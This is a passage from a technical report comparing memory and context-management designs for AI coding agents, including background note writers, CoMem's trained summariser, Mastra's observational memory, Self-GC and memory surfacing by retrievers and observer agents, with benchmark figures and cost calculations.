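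LangChain's *Delayed Background Memory Processing* therefore recommends waiting until the conversation has settled. LangMem can postpone the writing and cancel work that a newer message has made redundant. This saves tokens and gives the writer a more complete conversation. But a developer reports in the forum post *A recovery mechanism for LangMem's LocalReflectionExecutor to survive application restarts* that pending tasks disappear when the application restarts, apparently because LangMem keeps the queue only in RAM.

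A background note can arrive too late even when nothing goes wrong. Claude Code's extractor ran only at the end of a turn. If the agent discovered the nightly wipe at step 40 and the harness compacted the conversation at step 200, the agent would keep that information only if the summary included it. The extractor would presumably read the same summary, so it could not recover anything the summary omitted. A second agent working on the same project would not benefit straight away, because Claude Code loads the index at the start of a session.

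For this reason, it makes sense for the main agent to save urgent or explicitly requested facts at once and leave the rest to a background writer. Letta's current design and the spring 2026 version of Claude Code both divide the work this way. The drawback is that the store again has more than one writer.

### When two writers change the same memory

Suppose a consolidator reads a note that says the wipe happens every night. While it is rewriting the file, the main agent learns that the job now runs only on Sundays and corrects the note. If the consolidator then saves its own version, the correction is gone. The systems described here guard against such conflicts in different ways:

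| System | What starts the background writer | Protection against conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Letta, 2025 design | A set number of steps | Only the sleep-time agent can edit the shared blocks |
| Letta, December 2026 | A set number of steps, or compaction | Git records every change, and the agent can review proposed changes first |
| Claude Code's extractor, spring 2026 | The end of a turn | Skips messages during which the main agent saved a note |
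| Claude Code's consolidator, spring 2026 | 24 hours and five sessions | A lock file keeps out other consolidators |
| Anthropic's Dreams | A developer's request | Writes to a new store |
| DCPM | Idle time or a nightly schedule | Writes patterns to a separate graph and leaves the facts alone |

A consolidator in Claude Code takes the lock by writing its process ID to a file. It then rereads the file and gives up if it finds a different ID. *How Claude Dreams* points out that this can fail when two consolidators both see that no lock exists. If the first writes and checks its ID before the second writes, each will find its own ID and continue, and one may overwrite the other's results. As the blog posts describe it, the lock also does not stop the main agent or an extractor from editing a note during a consolidation.

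Writing to a new store avoids overwriting the original but can lose recent notes. Anthropic's Dreams starts by copying the original store and can take hours to finish. The new store will lack any notes that agents add to the original in the meantime, so a developer who simply replaces the original with the new store will lose those notes. DCPM's separation is safer because its two writers have different jobs, although a pattern can become outdated if the facts behind it change before the next nightly run.

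A version history lets someone find and reverse a conflict but does not prevent one. Letta's optional review might catch some conflicts earlier, though it uses more tokens. The reviewer is another run of the same agent, and Letta does not ask the user to approve the changes.

### What a tidy store can lose

Merging notes can remove the detail that a later task needs. In the earlier example, one note is about the nightly wipe and the other is about the script that tests must use instead of the old shortcut. A consolidator could reasonably merge them into "Tests must load their own data". This is shorter and still true, but an agent that reads it may use the shortcut again.

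A writer can also record a guess as a fact. In their published sleep-time prompt, Lin and colleagues tell the model to draw every possible conclusion and, when uncertain, to replace the old facts with the most likely new ones. The model can usually check such conclusions for a mathematics problem. But in a project's memory, "the query probably drops rows" could become "the query drops rows", and later sessions would have no sign that the claim had been uncertain.

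*How Claude Dreams* is too optimistic in arguing that these errors do little lasting damage because the next consolidation examines the same notes again and may correct them. The post calls the process idempotent, meaning that running it several times has the same effect as running it once, but a language model that rewrites the same notes twice can produce two different results. If the first run deleted the name of the script, the second can restore it only by searching the old session records, and nothing in the merged note suggests looking for a script. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also deletes old session records after a set period but keeps the memory files. After that, the detail is lost unless it also exists somewhere in the project. DCPM is better protected because it keeps the original text and all superseded facts, though its store grows as a result.

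LangChain warns that extracting too many memories makes searches less precise, while extracting too few leaves gaps.

Even a complete and accurate store helps only if the right note reaches the main agent. DCPM brings up a schema only when a search finds one of the facts that support it, so a pattern the nightly phase inferred correctly can go unused. Claude Code loads its index automatically, but the agent has to open individual notes itself, except when an experimental feature selects relevant files for it. Its spring 2026 instructions limit each index entry to about 150 characters. If the entry for the nightly wipe reads "Test database: maintenance schedule", an agent that suspects its query is wrong has little reason to open the file.

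## Summarising the history while the agent works

Background writers mostly save notes for later turns or sessions. A second model can also help with the task in progress by shortening the history that the main agent carries from step to step. Ordinary compaction shortens it too, but the agent stops while a model writes the summary. In *Slipstream*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that with frequent compaction, these pauses took 26% to 44% of the total running time on coding and web research tasks.

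A long history slows the agent down even without compaction. To generate each token, the server has to read the keys and values of the whole context from the GPU's memory. According to *CoMem* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the keys and values for 64,000 tokens take up 16 gigabytes in Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model. When a server handles many requests at once, reading them takes up most of the generation time.

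### How CoMem works

CoMem divides the work between two models. The memory model, Qwen3-4B, reads the full history of the task and writes a summary of at most 2,048 tokens. It is instructed to include names, actions and outcomes, and not to suggest what to do next. The main agent, a much larger model, has a prompt containing the task description, the latest summary and the most recent steps in full.

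Both models run at the same time. Every *k* steps, the harness asks for a new summary, and the agent continues with the old one. It switches to the new summary *k* steps later. Zhang and colleagues call this a *k*-step-off pipeline. With *k* = 2, the first eight steps go like this:

| Step | Summary in the prompt | Steps in full | Memory model | Agent's prompt cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | None | All so far | Idle | Kept |
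| 3–4 | None | All so far | Summarises steps 1–2 | Kept |
| 5 | Steps 1–2 | 3–4 | Starts on steps 1–4 | Rebuilt |
| 6 | Steps 1–2 | 3–5 | Same summary | Kept |
| 7 | Steps 1–4 | 5–6 | Starts on steps 1–6 | Rebuilt |
| 8 | Steps 1–4 | 5–7 | Same summary | Kept |

By step 6, the summary is three steps behind. The agent can still see those three steps in full, so it misses nothing recent, but the summary may contradict them. Suppose the agent suspects the query at step 2 and discovers at step 4 that the nightly job has emptied the database. At steps 5 and 6, the summary still lists the query as the likely cause, and the agent has to trust the later record instead.

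Because the summary comes before the recent steps in the prompt, the main agent's model has to process both again at steps 5 and 7, but only what is new at steps 6 and 8. A larger *k* makes this reprocessing less frequent but leaves the agent with an older summary.

The harness delays the switch to a new summary to avoid rebuilding the cache at every step, not because the memory model is slow. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, a summary took 3 to 4 seconds and a step of the main agent about 40, so the summary was usually ready long before the agent switched to it.

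CoMem's memory model writes each summary from the full history rather than from the previous summary, so a detail missing from one summary can return in the next. In ordinary compaction, each summary replaces the history and becomes the source for the next, so losses accumulate. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured these losses in agents that had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.9. The drawback of CoMem's approach is that the whole history has to fit into the memory model's context window, and the training inputs stopped at 32,768 tokens.

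### How short the summary has to be

A shorter context saves time on every token of output, but the agent's model first has to process the new text. Let *L*_full be the length of the full context and *L*_sum the length of the shortened one. *S* is the size of one token's keys and values, and *W* is the speed at which the GPU reads its memory. Reading a context of length *L* takes *L*·*S*/*W* seconds per output token, so the saving per output token is

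(*L*_full − *L*_sum)·*S* / *W*

If the model processes *P* input tokens per second, rebuilding the cache takes *L*_sum/*P* seconds. Over *Y* output tokens, the shorter context is faster when

*Y*·(*L*_full − *L*_sum)·*S* / *W* > *L*_sum / *P*

Dividing both sides by *L*_full and solving for the ratio gives

*L*_sum / *L*_full < 1 / [1 + *W* / (*Y*·*S*·*P*)]

Zhang and colleagues calculate the limit for Qwen3-32B on one A100 GPU, with *W* = 2,000 gigabytes per second, *S* = 0.0002 gigabytes, *P* = 3,000 tokens per second and *Y* = 1,000 tokens. *Y*·*S*·*P* is 600, so the limit is 1/(1 + 2,000/600) = 0.23. If the full context has 32,000 tokens, the shortened one can have at most 7,360. At that length, rebuilding takes about 2.45 seconds and saves about the same amount of time.

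Zhang and colleagues apply this limit to the summary alone, but the recent steps should also count towards the 7,360 tokens because the agent's model has to process them again too. In another respect the limit is too strict, because it assumes an output of 1,000 tokens, which corresponds to a single step, while CoMem rebuilds the cache only every *k* steps. With *k* = 4, *Y* is 4,000 and the limit rises to 0.55. The formula also leaves out the memory model's own computation and assumes that reading memory is the bottleneck, which is true only on a busy server.

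### Training on matching actions

A general instruction to summarise does not tell the memory model which details the agent will use. Zhang and colleagues therefore judge a summary by its effect. A summary is good if the agent acts on it as it would have acted on the full history. The training works as follows:

1. The agent attempts software problems with its full history, and the researchers record its action *a*\*ₜ at each step.
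2. For a given step, the memory model writes 16 alternative summaries of the history, leaving out the last *k* steps.
3. The agent reads each summary together with the last *k* steps and proposes an action *â*ₜ.
4. The summary's reward is the similarity of the two actions, *R*(*s*) = sim(*â*ₜ, *a*\*ₜ).

After a first stage of supervised training, the memory model learns from these rewards through GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. The agent is frozen, meaning that training does not change it. In *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Yi, Lei and colleagues (2026) see the need to train the agent as a drawback of having agents control their own context. Training a separate memory model avoids this. It also does not require running any tools once the researchers have recorded the actions.

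A reward for the next action can still teach the memory model to keep old facts, because some actions depend on them. In one run on a bug in Django, a web framework, the agent found between steps 12 and 18 that a function did not check an attribute. The summary at step 74 still contained this finding, and the agent used it to write the fix. Zhang and colleagues give one other example, but two selected cases do not show how often this happens.

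The reward treats the recorded action as correct, although agents with the full history often fail. Zhang and colleagues do not mention removing failed runs from the training data, so the memory model may have learned to reproduce some mistakes. A summary also gets a lower reward if it leads the agent to a different but equally good action.

### Results on real software problems

Zhang and colleagues tested CoMem on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified with three agents. In the table, "imitation only" is the memory model after supervised training, before GRPO. Speeds are relative to the same agent with its full history, measured on batches of 128 problems. With offloading, the server moves keys and values that do not fit on the GPU to ordinary memory instead of discarding them.

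| Agent | Memory | Solved | Tool calls | Speed | Speed with offloading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Full history | 40.4% | 34.4 | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| DeepSWE | Untrained memory model | 29.9% | 24.7 | 2.17× | 1.75× |
| DeepSWE | Imitation only | 39.8% | 35.6 | 1.81× | 1.53× |
| DeepSWE | Fully trained | 41.0% | 40.7 | 1.68× | 1.45× |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | Full history | 57.2% | 36.7 | 1.00× | 1.00× |
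| Qwen3-Coder-Max | No summary | 46.6% | 25.2 | 1.66× | 1.50× |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | Untrained memory model | 42.2% | 39.4 | 1.84× | 1.63× |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | Imitation only | 47.3% | 43.4 | 1.65× | 1.54× |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | Fully trained | 51.0% | 44.6 | 1.61× | 1.43× |
| GLM-4.7 | Full history | 69.0% | 55.1 | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| GLM-4.7 | No summary | 59.4% | 46.8 | 1.51× | 1.53× |
| GLM-4.7 | Untrained memory model | 58.3% | 49.3 | 1.62× | 1.66× |
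| GLM-4.7 | Imitation only | 61.3% | 52.7 | 1.56× | 1.60× |
| GLM-4.7 | Fully trained | 62.7% | 51.2 | 1.92× | 2.08× |

The two stronger agents ran faster with CoMem but solved fewer problems. GLM-4.7 ran about twice as fast but solved 62.7% of the problems instead of 69.0%, or roughly 31 fewer. The drop for Qwen3-Coder-Max was almost the same. DeepSWE, the weakest of the three, solved three more problems with CoMem than without it, which is too small a difference to mean much.

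In the rows without a summary, the agent saw only the task and its most recent steps, and GLM-4.7 still solved 59.4%. The memory model's trained summaries recovered only about a third of what GLM-4.7 lost without the full history, and about two-fifths of what Qwen3-Coder-Max lost.

Both of these agents did worse with an untrained memory model than with no summary, slightly for GLM-4.7 (1.1 points) and clearly for Qwen3-Coder-Max (4.4 points). There is no such comparison for DeepSWE. A larger model does not solve the problem by itself, since MemAgent, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained to compress long texts in general, also did worse than no summary, with 54.8% for GLM-4.7 and 43.2% for Qwen3-Coder-Max.

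A weak summariser also hurts some agents more than others. Salle and colleagues had the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries for agents that were replicating research papers. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as with its own summaries, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18. These scores come from only three papers, with two runs for each. CoMem's trained memory model was less sensitive to a change of agent. GLM-4.7 solved 61.9% of tasks with a memory model trained with Qwen3-Coder-Max, and 62.7% with its own. Switching to a harness with different tools lowered the score by only 0.3 points.

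On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, CoMem raised GLM-4.7's accuracy from 28.1% to 32.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the summaries filtered out irrelevant text from web pages. If so, shortening the history may help in web research, where most of what the agent reads is useless, even though it hurts in programming.

GLM-4.7 ran faster with trained summaries than with no summary, although the summaries made its prompt longer and it called more tools. This result is hard to explain, so part of the twofold speed-up may have a cause other than the shorter context.

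### Staleness and server load

Zhang and colleagues varied *k* with GLM-4.7:

| *k* | Solved | Speed with offloading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.2% | 1.53× |
| 2 | 64.2% | 2.07× |
| 4 | 62.7% | 2.08× |
| 8 | 62.4% | 2.07× |
| 16 | 60.2% | 1.64× |

With *k* between 2 and 8, the age of the summary makes little difference. The freshest summaries (*k* = 1) gave the lowest accuracy, below even that of no summary. Zhang and colleagues point to the time spent rebuilding the cache at every step, but that explains only the lower speed. More likely, accuracy fell because *k* also sets how many recent steps the agent sees in full, and with *k* = 1 it sees little more than the last one. The experiment therefore does not measure the effect of the summary's age alone, because an older summary always comes with more of the original history.

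CoMem is faster than using the full history only when the server is busy. With GLM-4.7, it ran at 0.86 times the speed of the full history when handling 32 problems at a time, 1.05 times at 64, 2.08 times at 128 and 2.52 times at 256. In a second test, with artificial text, CoMem became faster when the full history passed about 12,000 tokens with 64 agents running at once, and about 25,000 tokens with 32 agents. With 16 agents, there was hardly any difference even after 64 steps.

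These savings go to whoever runs the server, but a customer who pays by the token may pay more. Suppose CoMem rebuilds a prompt of 6,000 tokens every four steps. At the prices quoted earlier for Claude Fable 5.2, this costs about 1.6 cents per step, including the cached reads in between. Reading a full history of 32,000 tokens from the cache costs 0.6 cents per step. CoMem would become cheaper only when the full history exceeded about 80,000 tokens, and the cost of the memory model would raise that threshold.

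The memory model itself needs little hardware. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one server could write summaries for about 300 agents. Their figures imply a new summary every four or five steps. With a summary every two steps (*k* = 2), the same server could support only about 130 agents. Queueing does little harm as long as the summary arrives before the agent needs it. With 128 simultaneous requests, a summary would take about 72 seconds, which fits into two steps of 40 seconds but not into one.

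### Observational memory

CoMem replaces its summary every few steps and loses part of the cache each time. Mastra, a company that makes software for building agents, keeps the early part of the prompt stable instead. Its documentation, Mastra's *Observational Memory*, describes two background models. The Observer turns older messages into short, dated notes. The Reflector condenses the notes when there are too many. With the default settings, they work in a cycle:

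1. The Observer reads the new messages about every 6,000 tokens and prepares notes, which the main agent does not see yet.
2. When the messages reach 30,000 tokens, the harness adds the prepared notes to the end of the existing ones. It removes the messages they cover and keeps the last 6,000 tokens or so in full.
3. When the notes reach 40,000 tokens, the Reflector merges and shortens them.

If the Observer falls behind, the agent continues until it has 36,000 tokens of messages, then waits.

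The prompt starts with the instructions, followed by the notes and then the recent messages, and this order protects the cache. In *Announcing Observational Memory* (2026), Mastra engineer Tyler Barnes explains that adding new notes leaves the earlier ones unchanged, so the cache remains valid up to where the new notes begin. If 24,000 tokens of messages shrink to 4,000 tokens of notes, the model has to process those 4,000 tokens and reprocess the 6,000 tokens of recent messages. This happens once per 24,000 tokens of work. The cache for all the notes becomes invalid only when the Reflector rewrites them, which at this rate happens about once every ten cycles at first. Mastra reports that its users get 97% to 99% of their input from the cache.

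For agents that make long series of tool calls, Mastra advises raising the first threshold to between 60,000 and 80,000 tokens, because rereading cached text costs less than compressing it often. *CliffCompaction* (2026) applies the same reasoning to ordinary compaction. It leaves the context unchanged between compactions, so each cache rebuild is followed by many cheap reads.

The published evidence for observational memory comes from questions about past conversations. Barnes (2026), in *Observational Memory*, reports the results on LongMemEval, the benchmark on which BRIDGE scored 84.6% with GPT-4o:

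| What GPT-4o receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All conversations | 60.2% |
| Only the conversations that contain the answer | 82.4% |
| Observational memory's notes | 84.2% |

The notes were at least as useful to GPT-4o as the relevant conversations. With GPT-5-mini, the score rose to 94.9%. These results show that the notes preserve facts well enough to answer questions about them. Mastra has not published a comparable test of whether an agent finishes more tasks, or makes fewer mistakes, with notes in place of its history.

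Barnes says that his system, unlike compaction, never runs a full summarisation. This is true of the Observer, but the Reflector rewrites the whole log and condenses older notes more than recent ones. The oldest facts therefore pass through several rewrites, as they do in ordinary compaction. Mastra partly remedies this with an optional tool that lets the agent look up the original messages behind a group of notes, but the agent has to notice that it needs the exact wording.

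### Self-GC

Both systems rewrite the history as new text. *Self-GC* (Hao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), from the social-shopping company Xiaohongshu, mostly keeps the original text and selects which parts stay in the prompt. The name comes from garbage collection, the process by which a program frees computer memory it no longer needs.

The harness gives every user request and tool result an identifier. A separate planner model reads a copy of the history and can propose one of three actions for each item:

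- Fold: the item moves to separate storage, and a pointer remains in the prompt so that the agent can retrieve it word for word.
- Mask: the beginning and end of the item stay, while the repetitive middle goes.
- Prune: the item disappears from the prompt, with no guarantee that the agent can get it back.

The planner can propose pruning a failed command, masking a repetitive log, or folding a long report that the user may want to revise. The harness tries the plan on a copy of the history, discards any action that affects the latest turn, and applies the rest between turns. This check is needed because 12 to 25 of about 330 plans, depending on the model, would have shortened the latest turn.

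Removing text from the middle of the history also breaks the cache, so the harness first estimates whether the plan is worth applying:

benefit ≈ *N*·(*C* − *C*′) − *L*_cache − *L*_GC

*N* is the expected number of later model calls. *C* and *C*′ are the input costs of a call before and after the change. *L*_cache is the cost of rebuilding the cache, and *L*_GC is the cost of the planner.

Suppose a plan removes 40,000 of 100,000 tokens and makes the model reprocess 50,000 of the rest. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, each later call becomes 0.8 cents cheaper, but the rebuild costs an extra 49 cents. The plan pays for itself after about 61 calls, not counting the cost of the planner. If writing to the cache cost 12.5 times as much as reading from it, as on most older Claude models, it would take about 14 calls. In Xiaohongshu's own system, applying a plan immediately was worthwhile when it removed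 more than 30% of the context. Smaller plans can wait until the cache expires, when the rebuild would happen anyway.

Hao and colleagues tested Self-GC on recorded sessions with real users. They stopped each session partway, shortened the history and asked GPT-5.5 whether the result still contained everything the rest of the session went on to use. The table shows how much text each method removed and how often it kept all the necessary details:

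| Method | 33 hard sessions: removed | Details kept | 332 ordinary sessions: removed | Details kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold the oldest turns | 63.5% | 66.7% | 40.2% | 87.5% |
| Delete tool outputs | 67.9% | 69.7% | 47.8% | 77.7% |
| Mask tool outputs, then delete | 61.9% | 54.5% | 47.8% | 80.1% |
| Fold turns and delete outputs | 69.9% | 57.6% | 46.3% | 83.7% |
| Self-GC | 44.0% | 84.8% | 31.5% | 92.8% |

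Self-GC kept the necessary details more often, but it also removed less text, and removing less makes any method safer. Hao and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal amounts of removed text. On the hard sessions, Self-GC succeeded in 28 of 33 cases and the best fixed rule in 23, but their confidence intervals overlap. On the ordinary sessions, Self-GC's lead over folding the oldest turns was 2.7 points at first and 5.3 points after a second round of judging on 20 disputed cases.

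In one session, the user had repeatedly warned the agent not to replace a table's header. A fixed rule that folded the oldest turns hid that warning behind a summary. Self-GC removed the failed attempts around the warning but left the warning in view.

In live use, Self-GC reduced the main agent's average input by 10% to 15% during the day. That figure excludes the planner's tokens, and accounts were assigned by the first letter of the user's email address rather than at random. *LLMs Take Out the Agent’s Trash* points out that the offline tests measured whether details were kept, not the quality of the agent's work.

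### Predicting what the agent will need

All three designs assume that a memory model can predict what the main agent will need. CoMem trains the memory model to do this, and the other two rely on instructions. Chen and colleagues studied what happens when the prediction is wrong, and about 90% of the failures they found came from missing information. In one run, an agent had three candidate answers to a question, and the summary left out the correct one. The agent investigated the other two and never returned to it.

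Their system, Slipstream, lets the agent continue with its full history while the summary is being written, usually for two to four steps. A judge model then checks the finished summary against those steps to see whether it contains the facts the agent relied on and supports the same plan. If not, the harness repairs the summary before the agent starts to use it.

With Qwen3.5-9B as the agent, this raised the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved from 20–23% to 29–31%, depending on how often compaction ran. Writing the summary in parallel without the check saved time but did not improve accuracy. Even a judge with 2 billion parameters produced most of the gain. The tests started compaction at only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, far earlier than most coding agents would need it, so the benefit may be smaller in ordinary use.

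In *SpecCompact* (An, Feng and Yin, 2026), a small model drafts the sections of a summary in parallel, and the large model accepts or repairs each line. This made compaction 2.0 to 5.6 times as fast, with mixed effects on the tasks that followed. The large model can catch a bad line, but like any summariser it has no information about the agent's next steps.

Slipstream's check covers only the steps that the agent takes while it waits. On SWE-bench Verified, 88% of the errors that showed up at all did so within three steps, but the check can miss the loss of a rule that becomes relevant much later. Summaries also tend to lose such rules. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that the next summary dropped 6% of users' instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that models write down what they need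 to continue the task, and a model can continue, though not correctly, without a record of what is banned.

CoMem's reward probably has the same weakness. A ban changes the agent's next action only at the rare step where the agent would otherwise break it. At every other step, a summary without the ban earns the same reward as one with it. SWE-bench Verified would hardly reveal the problem, because the task description stays in the prompt and no user adds instructions during the task. Self-GC at least instructs its planner to preserve users' corrections.

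A fact that the agent comes across by chance is just as easy to lose. Suppose it sees the schedule of the nightly wipe at step 12 and runs the failing test at step 300. The schedule doesn't affect anything the agent does in between, so a memory model could easily drop it. Self-GC might fold it instead of deleting it, but the agent would then have to connect the empty table with a pointer to an old tool result and decide to open that result.

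## Surfacing memories the agent did not ask for

An agent won't search for a note if nothing in its context suggests that the note exists. If it attributes the zero rows to a mistake in its query, for example, it never looks up the note about the nightly wipe. Some designs therefore leave the decision to search to fixed code or a second model, which follows the main agent's work, searches the store and adds what it finds to the agent's context. These designs differ in what they use as the query, how much text they insert and how soon it arrives.

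### A search at every tool call

Tim Kellogg, a developer, describes the simplest version in *Ambient Associative Memory*, a blog post from May 2026. His agents kept making the same mistakes. After each one, the agent correctly stated what it should do next time and the lesson went into its rules, but once the rules piled up, the agents ignored them. Kellogg's harness now works as follows:

1. The agent makes a tool call.
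2. The harness searches an index of all the agent's memory files at the same time.
3. The agent receives the tool's output and the three best matches. Each match is 8 to 12 words long and comes with the path of the file and the position in it.

If a snippet looks useful, the agent can open the file at that position. Kellogg does not specify what text is used as the query. Because the search starts at the same time as the tool call, the query can include the call and earlier steps but not the call's output. In the example, the zero rows from the test run can enter the query only at the next tool call.

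Such short snippets need a different kind of embedding. An ordinary embedding model computes one vector for a chunk of 250 to 500 tokens, so a search can identify the right chunk but not the right sentence in it. A late-interaction model computes one vector for every token, both in the chunk and in the query. The usual score for a query *q* and a chunk *d* is

score(*q*, *d*) = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos( *q*ᵢ, *d*ⱼ )

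The search finds the token *d*ⱼ in the chunk that is most similar to each query token *q*ᵢ, then adds up these similarities. The interaction is "late" because the model embeds the query and the chunk separately before the search compares them, whereas a reranker reads the two together.

Suppose the query contains the words "test", "zero" and "rows", and a chunk contains the note about the wipe. With invented similarities, the comparison might look like this:

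| | nightly | job | wipes | test | database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| test | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | **0.9** | 0.4 |
| zero | 0.1 | 0.0 | **0.5** | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| rows | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | **0.6** |

The chunk scores 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.0. The word "test" has the highest single value, so the harness extracts it with a few words on either side: "nightly job wipes the test database and nobody reloads the data".

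The short format matters because the search runs so often. Across 300 tool calls, adding three 500-token chunks per call would put 450,000 tokens into the context. Three snippets with their paths, at perhaps 100 tokens per call in total, would add 30,000.

Comparing every token with every other was too slow for Kellogg's whole index, so he searches in two stages. He embeds the text in chunks of 32,000 tokens and averages the token vectors into one vector for roughly every 100 tokens. He first searches using only these averages, then runs the full comparison on the 100 best matches.

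The token most similar to the query is not always in the most informative sentence. If a note has the heading "Report test" and explains the wipe two sentences later, the snippet may show only the heading. Kellogg gives no figures on whether his agents now repeat fewer mistakes, and he doubts he has found the best version of the idea.

### A retriever that races the agent

Kellogg's agent has to wait for each search. In the same post, he describes how a developer known on Bluesky as 3fz avoids this. Her retriever runs in a background thread while the main agent continues. It searches a database of the agent's past experiences and passes the results through a reranker.

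The harness can add a memory only at a tool-call boundary, when a tool has returned its output and the model is about to read it. It adds the memory to that output at the first boundary by which the retriever has finished its search.

Suppose that a search takes 1.5 seconds and starts together with a tool call, that the model needs 4 seconds to choose each action, and that its next action is to read a file, which takes 0.1 seconds. The timings here are invented:

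| | Fast call: reading a file | Slow call: running the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tool returns its output | 0.1 s | 30.0 s |
| Search finishes | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Next tool returns its output | 4.2 s | 34.1 s |
| Memory arrives | 4.2 s | 30.0 s |
| Actions chosen without it | One | None |

If the harness waited for the search, as Kellogg's does, the fast call would take 1.5 seconds instead of 0.1, and a hundred such calls would add 140 seconds to the task. The racing retriever adds no delay, but the agent sometimes acts once more before the memory arrives. Kellogg thinks racing is probably the right choice for a large index. With a small local index like the one Khan and Lipizzi measured, and no reranker, the search would almost always finish before the call does.

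Finishing a search before a slow tool returns is less useful than it appears from the table. The search that finishes at 1.5 seconds started before the test had produced any output, so it can only find notes related to the test command. A search for the zero rows cannot start before 30.0 seconds. It finishes at 31.5 seconds and delivers its result at 34.1 seconds, after the agent has chosen its next action.

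In 3fz's agent, this retriever supplements other kinds of memory. The agent also edits its own notes, the harness searches at the start of each user turn, and a second language model extracts new memories as the agent works. The background search is meant to bring up things the agent would not have known to look for, which she calls spontaneous recall. Kellogg's account includes no measurements of how often it succeeds.

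### Claude Code's memory selector

A language model can also choose memories by reading a list of what is available. Claude Code had such a selector in spring 2026, but only outside readings of its code describe it. According to Chou (2026), in *Deep Dive into Claude Code Harness*, Anthropic accidentally published the source code with version 2.1.88 on March 31, 2026. *findRelevantMemories.ts*, a Chinese-language walkthrough of the file of that name, explains how the selector works:

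1. When the user sends a message, the harness reads the first 30 lines of each memory file, which contain the type of memory and a one-line description. It considers at most the 200 most recently changed files.
2. It leaves out files that it has already surfaced in the session.
3. It sends the user's message and a list of the remaining files, with their dates and descriptions, to a Claude Sonnet model.
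4. Sonnet returns up to five file names, and the harness discards any that do not exist.

Another reading, *MEMORY.md is a pointer index*, explains that the harness then inserts the text of the chosen files as attachments, so the main agent does not need a tool call to read them. *Memory System* adds that the selection starts as soon as the harness begins to process the message. The Chinese walkthrough gives its own estimate of 200 to 500 milliseconds for Sonnet's response time.

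Sonnet's instructions are to choose only files that are certain to help. The harness can also give Sonnet the names of tools the agent has used recently. Sonnet should then skip notes on how to use those tools but still include warnings about them, because an agent already using a tool presumably doesn't need the usage notes but may still need a warning about a bug.

The selector chooses notes without reading them. Given only the vague entry "Test database: maintenance schedule", Sonnet should leave out the note about the wipe. A description such as "Nightly job empties the test database" would make the note much more likely to be selected.

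The larger problem is that the selector chooses these unrequested memories at the start of a turn, using the user's message as the query. Retrieve-then-execute retrieves at the same moment and with nearly the same information. Sonnet can make a connection that a vector search would miss, but it cannot use the zero rows, which appear later in the turn. It runs again when the user next writes, for instance to complain that the report is still empty.

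As of November 2026, Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's memory does not mention the selector. It says the agent opens memory files with its ordinary file tools when it needs them. Anthropic may have changed or removed the selector, or kept it without documenting it.

The guide does describe a simpler way to surface text during a turn. A user can write a rule and attach it to certain file paths, and the harness loads the rule when the agent reads or edits a matching file. A rule about the nightly wipe, attached to the folder of report tests, would reach the agent as soon as it opened the test. This requires no search and no second model, but the user has to write the rule and predict which files the agent will open.

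### Observers that leave notes

A search run at a tool call can match the text of recent steps, but it does not interpret them. An observer is a second agent that reads the conversation, searches memory as it sees fit and sends messages to the main agent. It might detect that the main agent has edited the same query three times without effect.

Cameron (2026), in *Claude Subconscious*, presents an observer that Letta released in January 2026 as a plug-in for Claude Code. The plug-in sends the transcript of each session to a Letta agent, which runs on a different model. By default, the Letta agent keeps eight memory blocks, for such things as the user's preferences, unfinished work and recurring difficulties. It can also search the web. The plug-in passes its results to Claude in two ways:

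- It copies the memory blocks into CLAUDE.md, the file of standing instructions that Claude Code loads at the start of a session.
- It places any new messages from the observer in front of the user's next prompt, which Cameron calls whispering.

In Cameron's example, the user asks Claude to release the plug-in, and Claude replies that it does not know how. The observer writes that the plug-in is already available, because Claude Code installs plug-ins directly from their Git repositories. Claude reads this only when the user writes again. Cameron says the observer is "always one step behind", which in this report's terms is a whole turn and can mean hundreds of steps.

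The memory blocks may take longer still. Anthropic's guide says Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md when a session starts and again after compaction, so a change to a block may not reach Claude until the next session or compaction. i-SCOOP's *Why Claude Subconscious matters* describes a version with separate modes for short messages and full memory blocks. That version also runs code around tool use, so notes could arrive within a turn.

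Kent Overstreet, who created the Linux file system bcachefs, wrote *consciousness* with his AI agent, Proof of Concept. It describes a coding tool with background agents that surface memories and reflect on the conversation. The code change *Wire subconscious agents through Mind via AutoAgent* turned these background agents into forks of the main agent, which are copies that start with everything in its context and then receive their own instructions.

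When the main agent finishes a turn, the harness can start three forks. One runs after every turn, unless its previous run is still going, and surfaces memories before updating the store. Another writes a journal after every 20,000 bytes of conversation, and the third writes a short reflection after every 100,000.

The surfacing fork searches a graph that links related notes. It names two to four notes as starting points, and the search follows links outward from them, favouring notes that connect several starting points. This is called spreading activation. A search that starts from a note about the report test and another about the database could reach the note about the nightly wipe, even if the notes have few words in common. The fork's instructions limit it to about five notes per run, and it can continue from the same place next time. It should generally surface only one or two memories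 at once and prefer short ones.

Overstreet's prompt also instructs the memory model to watch for bad habits, such as explaining away contradictory data or starting to program before understanding the problem, and to look for earlier feedback about any it notices. The prompt describes such corrections as "the highest-value thing you can do". Text matching alone would rarely find this feedback, because an agent with a bad habit seldom writes anything that resembles the advice against it.

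In this version, the forks' results take a long time to reach the main agent. When a turn ends, the harness collects the results of forks that have finished and then starts new ones. A fork that starts after the first turn can finish within seconds, but the harness does not collect its memory until the second turn ends, so the main agent first uses it in the third. The previous version added memories before the user's message, but the agent could not start the turn until the search had finished.

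### A fork or a separate model

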